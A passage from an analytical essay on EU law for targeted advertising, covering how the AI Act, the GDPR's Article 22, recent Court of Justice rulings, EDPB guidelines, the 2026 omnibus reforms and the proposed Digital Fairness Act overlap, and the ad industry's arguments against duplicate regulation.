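The provider will have to manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The deployer, meaning the business that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. A platform that builds and runs its own targeting tool may be both provider and deployer. An employer that uses a general advertising tool for recruitment may become the provider under Article 25 if the tool's maker never intended that use.

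The GDPR's requirements also apply, but it is less clear whether Article 22 does. Not showing someone a vacancy might count as a decision about them, and missing the chance of a job can be serious. The EDPB considers that a recommender system's choice of what to show people *may* be a decision under Article 22, notably where the consequences are serious. A woman whom the system wrongly excludes has a right to see her profile, but in practice she will not think to ask about an ad she never saw. The AI Act's duty to look for bias in advance applies whether or not she finds out.

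### Does the Act regulate the same conduct twice?

The job ad is a good test of the complaint about double regulation because both laws regulate it heavily. A company that only develops and sells recruitment software faces little duplication, because its customers are normally the controllers under the GDPR. Recital 78 GDPR only encourages such producers to take data protection into account, so the AI Act's binding requirements for high-risk systems add to their obligations.

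The deployer's position is different. The employer will often be both a deployer and a controller, with duties under each law to inform people and to look after the same system. Lawmakers anticipated this, and three provisions limit the repetition:

- Article 26(9) has deployers use the provider's information about the system when they carry out the impact assessment that the GDPR requires.
- Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Under Article 27(4), where a GDPR assessment already meets part of this duty, the new assessment only complements it.
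- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that rely on an Annex III system's output, but only where EU law does not already provide that right.

Article 86 also shows why some overlap is useful. It covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI, most of which fall outside Article 22 GDPR. Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer placing a job ad does not have to carry out the second assessment.

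Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, divided Annex III of the AI Act into 25 high-risk conditions. They found that the GDPR requires an impact assessment for 22 of them and may require one for the other three, depending on the circumstances. The industry could fairly cite this as evidence that the GDPR covered these uses first, but the finding concerns only when an assessment is necessary. It does not establish whether the two laws' assessments have the same content or whether the same company must carry them out.

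Pandit and Rintamäki treat the overlap as an opportunity to reuse information. A GDPR assessment already describes the purpose, the data, the people affected and the safeguards, and much of this can go into the assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act. They also counted 94 conditions that can trigger a GDPR assessment across the EU and its three partner countries in the European Economic Area. Each national authority publishes its own list, so the same processing may need an assessment in one country but not in another. This complicates the argument that the GDPR is a settled framework that newer laws would disturb.

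The industry has a fair complaint about supervision. Data protection authorities keep all their powers, and the AI Act creates a separate system of market surveillance, so one recruitment tool can fall under two regulators with different priorities. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, finds numerous overlaps between the laws and in some cases "tension and inconsistency". She attributes this partly to the AI Act being product safety law with a concern for individual rights, while the GDPR protects a fundamental right directly.

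In its 2025 white paper, IAB Europe was more moderate on this subject than in its Data Act campaign. It wanted risk assessments under the two laws to align, "avoiding duplication", and welcomed the joint guidelines that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing. It did not contend that the GDPR made the AI Act unnecessary. *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) reported in June that an EDPB official had outlined the guidelines at a conference in Dublin. They might allow companies to put both impact assessments in one document. The official added that anyone who needs a fundamental rights assessment will most likely need a GDPR one too, but not necessarily the reverse.

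That would answer much of what IAB Europe asked for, but the two bodies appear not to have published even a draft by early December 2026. The guidelines on high-risk systems are also late. Article 6(5) set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission published its draft on 19 May and seems not to have adopted a final version. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* gives the end of the year as the target. These delays support the industry's complaint about legal uncertainty more than its complaint about duplication, but the remedy for missing guidance is to publish it rather than do without the law.

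### The AI omnibus of 2026

The EU has since amended the Act through the AI omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities, which made compliance harder than expected. Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that only one of the promised standards had appeared by October.

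On bias correction, the AI Act relaxes data protection law instead of repeating it. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. The omnibus extended this permission to deployers and, exceptionally, to systems that are not high-risk. A company could therefore use data on ethnicity to check whether its job ads reach some groups less often than others. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the data protection authorities supported the idea in principle but insisted on strict necessity, a standard that the Commission's proposal had weakened and the final law restored.

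Parliament and the Council also responded directly to the complaint about duplication. The Commission may now limit requirements of the AI Act where certain EU product safety laws already give equivalent protection. This is close to the test that Kovařík had proposed for transport and tourism, and it shows that lawmakers were willing to remove duplicate duties. The GDPR is not one of those laws, so from December 2027 a recruiter will have to meet the AI Act's requirements for targeted job ads however well it complies with the GDPR. Until then, the GDPR is the main law regulating those ads, apart from the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act.

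## The dispute since 2025 over Article 22 and further advertising rules

The GDPR's protection of people who see targeted ads depends partly on how broadly Article 22 applies. Since the 2018 guidelines, two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have broadened its scope. Both concerned credit checks, but they made the EDPB's return to advertising in 2025 more consequential. Meanwhile, the industry has turned its wider argument, that existing law is enough, to a proposed consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act.

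### Two credit cases and the ad auction

In the first case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. Had the Court accepted this, SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it had not calculated it. The Court rejected the argument in December 2023. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the Court ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it.

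The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held in February 2025 that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A formula alone does not meet this duty, though an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must still give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

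Suppose a data company labels a woman as unlikely to repay a loan, and a lender's software therefore never bids to show her its ads. After *SCHUFA*, the data company would not be exempt from Article 22 merely because the lender's software acted last. The Court's reasoning fits cases where a label leads to exclusion better than cases where it leads to inclusion. The label alone can keep the woman from seeing the ad, but if the software does bid, whether she sees it also depends on the lender's budget and rival bids. That makes it harder to argue that anyone drew strongly on the label.

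But the rulings kept the requirement of a legal or similarly significant effect. In both cases a company refused someone a contract they had asked for. The woman has not applied for a loan and can still visit the lender's website. Under *SCHUFA*, more companies may therefore be responsible for a significant decision, but the ruling does not make the effect of an ordinary ad significant.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has a similar limit. If an ad did meet the threshold, the company responsible would have to explain how it used the person's data to select or exclude them, and a general reference to "your interests" would not be enough. This could be very difficult. In their *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2025*, Zard, Goga and colleagues, who study online advertising, point out that older systems at least record the audience an advertiser chose. AI-based targeting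 often infers its criteria as it runs and does not record them in a form that anyone could pass on.

### Paragraph 62

In September 2025, the EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 3/2025* on how the DSA and the GDPR fit together. In paragraph 62, the Board wrote that advertising on platforms might fall under Article 22, "depending upon the particular characteristics of the case". It repeated the four factors from the 2018 guidelines, including tracking across websites and the use of known vulnerabilities, and added that companies should consider such factors "at the level of each individual advertisement delivery". A company that bids in millions of auctions a day would probably find this the hardest part to apply, though the industry's replies concentrated on the principle.

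On 31 October, IAB Europe (2025) replied jointly with six national associations, including Alliance Digitale in France and BVDW in Germany. They wanted the final text to make clear that showing someone an ad, even a personalised one, is not in itself the kind of decision Article 22 covers. They argued that advertising is "fundamentally distinct" from credit scoring or selecting people for jobs.

Much of this is compatible with the draft. The Board had suggested only that some personalised ads might be significant decisions. The contrast with employment is less convincing. The AI Act lists placing targeted job ads as a form of recruitment, so EU lawmakers did not regard advertising and employment as fundamentally distinct.

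The advertising technology company Criteo (2025) ran into the same difficulty when it cited the AI Act in its own reply. It objected that the EDPB's reading did not match the Act's newer classification of risks, because Annex III does not include advertising or personalised advertising "as such". This is true of the annex, but it does include some uses of advertising, and listing particular uses is rather close to the case-by-case approach that Criteo was disputing. Annex III also has a different purpose from Article 22, since it determines which systems need special safeguards in advance, while Article 22 concerns the effect of a particular decision on a particular person.

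Criteo also argued that many companies work with pseudonymised data and cannot know that someone is vulnerable. That may often be true, and a company without such knowledge would not be "using knowledge of the vulnerabilities", in the draft's wording. But a company can have that knowledge even when its data is pseudonymised, because software can attach the label "searches for help with debt" to a random number as easily as to a name.

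The German Advertising Federation (ZAW) went further than IAB Europe. In its *Response to the EDPB public consultation on Guidelines 3/2025* (2025), it argued that an ad is an act of communication protected by freedom of expression, not a decision about the person who sees it. This is a reasonable description of the ad but not of the targeting. Before an ad is shown, software has decided that one person should receive it and another should not, usually by evaluating both.

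ZAW's practical objection is stronger. A company whose ads fell under Article 22 would in effect need explicit consent, on top of the consent it already needs to read data from the person's device. ZAW predicted more complicated banners and more "consent fatigue". It also warned that all advertising would require explicit opt-in, but that would follow only if all advertising met Article 22's threshold.

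Zard and colleagues, by contrast, wanted the Board to say more definitely which advertising may trigger Article 22. They proposed naming as examples personalised prices and ads for jobs, housing and financial services, including decisions to withhold an ad. Platforms that target people in these ways could ask for a separate consent, which would confine ZAW's double consent to a few kinds of advertising. A short list of examples would also give companies more certainty than four open-ended factors.

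The EDPB (2026) reports that its consultation received 33 replies, 18 of them from companies and business associations. It adopted the final guidelines on 17 September 2026. ZAW had asked it to delete the passages on Article 22, but the EDPB kept a section on automated decisions in its chapter on advertising. It added a footnote in response to the complaint that it interpreted the article too broadly. The EDPB accepted the industry's view on a smaller point, that "legal obligation" is the most appropriate legal basis for the data processing needed to meet the DSA's transparency rules for ads. It also met the board of national DSA regulators, after IAB Europe and others had complained that it was interpreting the DSA without the regulators.

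### Can Article 22 support both arguments?

In its 2022 paper on the Data Act, IAB Europe cited Article 22 as part of the law that already regulated profiling. In 2025 it argued that personalised advertising, which depends on profiling, does not in itself come under that article.

The two positions are not strictly contradictory. Profiling also includes credit scoring, to which Article 22 plainly applies, and most of the GDPR's rules on profiling are in other articles, which can be strict. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the Court of Justice held in 2023, without relying on Article 22, that Meta could not use legitimate interests as a basis for personalising ads on its social network without users' consent. So even if Article 22 "does not bite" for most ad delivery, as Rijo writes, other GDPR rules can still restrict it.

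However, reconciling the positions this way concedes a good deal. Outside Article 22, nobody has a right to have a person reconsider why they did or did not see an ad. The articles on consent, information and objection mostly protect people who read notices and act on them. They cover how a company uses data, and only indirectly how an ad affects someone. If Article 22 rarely applies to advertising, a new rule against harmful targeting would rarely duplicate it.

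The industry also wants a narrow reading of some of the articles that remain. In the same reply, IAB Europe asked the EDPB to confirm that Article 9's strict rules on sensitive data apply only if a company intends to infer such data and does so. The Board had said in its draft that the company's aim does not matter. Zard and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that uses location data to find people who visit places of worship, without being programmed to look for religion. Article 9 would probably not apply in this case under IAB Europe's reading.

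There is a reasonable argument for that reading, since almost any browsing record could reveal something sensitive and companies need to know which data counts. But the claim that the GDPR already covers profiling is a weaker reason to reject new rules when those making it are also asking regulators to narrow the GDPR.

### The data omnibus would reword Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the data omnibus. The present text sets out a right with three exceptions: contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The new text would permit significant automated decisions only in those three cases. The Commission's stated aim was legal certainty.

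Rijo writes that the Commission tried to change the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. The new wording would sound more permissive, but it would still allow automated decisions "only" in three cases and so prohibit them in all others. The change of tone may therefore matter less than a change to the contract exception. Under the 2018 guidelines, an automated decision is not necessary for a contract if an effective and less intrusive alternative exists. Under the new wording, a company could rely on the exception even if an employee could have made the decision. A bank that can afford loan officers would therefore find it easier to automate its refusals, although applicants would still have the right to contest them and ask for human intervention.

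Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, said in November 2026 that simplification does not mean "lowering standards or weakening protections", as Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. For borrowers, the change to the contract exception is hard to reconcile with that assurance.

The rewording would change very little for advertisers. It keeps the threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect, so it does not settle the argument over paragraph 62. The wider contract exception would not help advertisers much either, because profiling visitors for ads is rarely necessary for a contract to use a website.

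The industry has more to gain from the omnibus's rules on cookies. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council agreed its version on 21 October 2026. Under this version, websites would not need consent for cookies that limit how often someone sees an ad or that measure contextual ads, which match the page rather than the person. In return, a site would have to wait four months after a visitor refuses consent before asking again. Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October, and trilogues cannot begin until it does. On 3 December, Pliauškaitė still described the proposal in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* as taking shape in the legislative process.

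### The Digital Fairness Act

The industry began campaigning against the planned Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law for online services, before the EDPB published its draft. On 14 July 2025, IAB Europe (2025) and ten other associations wrote to two commissioners about the Act, asking the Commission to enforce existing laws first and to propose new ones only as "a last resort". They wrote that personalised ads already come under the GDPR, the DSA, the ePrivacy Directive (which covers cookies) and the Digital Markets Act (which restricts the largest platforms' market power).

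The letter specifically addressed ads based on profiling children and ads based on profiling with sensitive data, both of which the DSA bans on online platforms. For other companies, the associations relied on the GDPR's general restrictions. On children, they cited the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, which are also the source of the four factors the industry disputed in October.

They added that the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law had shown "no lack of rules" but a need for better enforcement. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the review also concluded that the main consumer laws were still fit for purpose in principle but were becoming less effective against manipulative design, influencer marketing and personalisation.

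In October 2025 IAB Europe (2025) told the Commission that the GDPR, the DSA, the ePrivacy Directive and the EU's laws on unfair commercial practices and audiovisual media already regulate digital advertising "comprehensively". It did not list the AI Act, which the July letter had mentioned only in connection with manipulative design. A year later, according to medianet's *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act* (2026), IAB Austria supports IAB Europe's position and includes the AI Act among four laws that it says already form a comprehensive framework.

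Adding the AI Act helps the argument only through the Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which has no direct counterpart in the GDPR. The Act adds almost nothing for ordinary targeted ads.

The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026. Article 12 would prohibit traders from targeting ads by profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or if they use sensitive data. It would exempt online platforms that the DSA's bans already cover.

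Article 12 would therefore cover roughly what the July letter's phrase "for online platforms" left out. A newspaper's website is not normally an online platform under the DSA, because the publisher chooses the articles. Under the GDPR, a reader of that website can explicitly consent to ads based on health data. Article 12 would remove that option. IAB Europe can object, as it did over the Data Act, that the EU would again be prohibiting what the GDPR allows under conditions, but it would then be objecting to a stricter rule, not a duplicate one.

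The proposal is narrower than some of its opponents suggest. IAB Austria criticised possible restrictions based on "dynamic vulnerability" or "emotional stress". Its vice-president said that detecting a user's emotional state in real time would require companies to collect the very data that the GDPR protects. This is a good argument against a duty to detect vulnerability, but a weaker one against a ban on exploiting a weakness that a company has already inferred. Article 12 contains neither. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal left out a ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, which had been the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment.

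Someone whom software has identified as in debt could therefore still see ads for high-interest loans. A separate article on personalised *prices* would protect people the trader knows are vulnerable, if the pricing is reasonably likely to harm them. Both articles make clear that traders need not collect more data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable, which answers much of IAB Austria's concern.

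Writing for CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) objected in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* that the proposal goes against the Commission's recent pledge to cut red tape. The best evidence for the overlap may be outside Article 12, in Article 10, which would ban manipulative design on every trader's website in words close to the DSA's. The GDPR and the current consumer directives also cover some of the same practices. But the DSA's ban applies only to platforms and excludes practices that those laws cover, so Article 10 would fill a gap as well as repeat some rules.

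BEUC welcomed the proposal's "clearer guardrails" in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, but the journalist Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed opportunity"), called the proposal patchwork that leaves people unprotected against online tracking and the trade in their data. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the law would apply only a year after it enters into force.

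### Missing rules or missing enforcement?

Two weeks before the proposal, the European Commission published its *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), which contradicts the word "comprehensively". The study finds that much innovation in the market has moved away from the aims of EU law on privacy, safety and fair competition, and that AI could make this worse. It also identifies gaps in the legislation that lawmakers could fill to improve transparency and users' control. Zard was a major contributor to a Commission study on online advertising that was forthcoming in 2025. That was probably this study, so it and the researchers' submission may not be fully independent.

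Some of the study's evidence also helps the industry's case. It finds that the DSA has "so far failed" to make clear whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work. As IAB Europe argues, a law that is not yet achieving its purpose may need enforcement or more time before legislators replace it with a new one.

The DSA requires platforms to tell people the main parameters that determine who sees each ad. Zard and colleagues report that YouTube often offers only "Because of your interests". In one experiment there, test profiles that had opted out of personalisation saw ads triggered by their search terms, but the explanations mentioned only age and general location. On smaller platforms, many ads use a technical standard from IAB Tech Lab, for which IAB Europe wrote implementation guidelines. Zard and colleagues argue that none of the standard's three parameters, "profiling",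 "basic advertising" and "precise geo-location", gives people the meaningful information that the DSA requires. The problem is therefore mainly one of compliance with an existing rule, and the industry is partly responsible for it.

But better enforcement would not solve every problem they found. An advertiser can place an ad for a health supplement beside YouTube videos called "Coping with depression" and reach many people who have depression or fear that they do. The advertiser need not process anyone's personal data to do this, so the practice may fall outside both the GDPR's rules on sensitive data and the DSA's ban. Zard and colleagues asked the EDPB to treat such "contextual micro-targeting" as profiling. Guidelines can hardly do that, because the GDPR defines profiling as the processing of personal data. If lawmakers consider the practice harmful, they will need a new rule. They might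 reasonably decide not to make one, since advertisers have always placed ads beside related articles, and a ban could penalise the contextual advertising that privacy campaigners usually prefer.

A recent German case supports the industry's view that the GDPR can deal with some of the most sensitive targeting. Berlin's data protection authority found that four political parties, the CDU, the SPD, the Greens and the Left, had broken the GDPR by aiming Facebook ads at people according to their political interests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting* that the authority issued its decisions on 24 September 2026 over ads from 2021. The GDPR was in force throughout, but the authority took about five years to apply it, and its case against a fifth party, the AfD, was still open in October.
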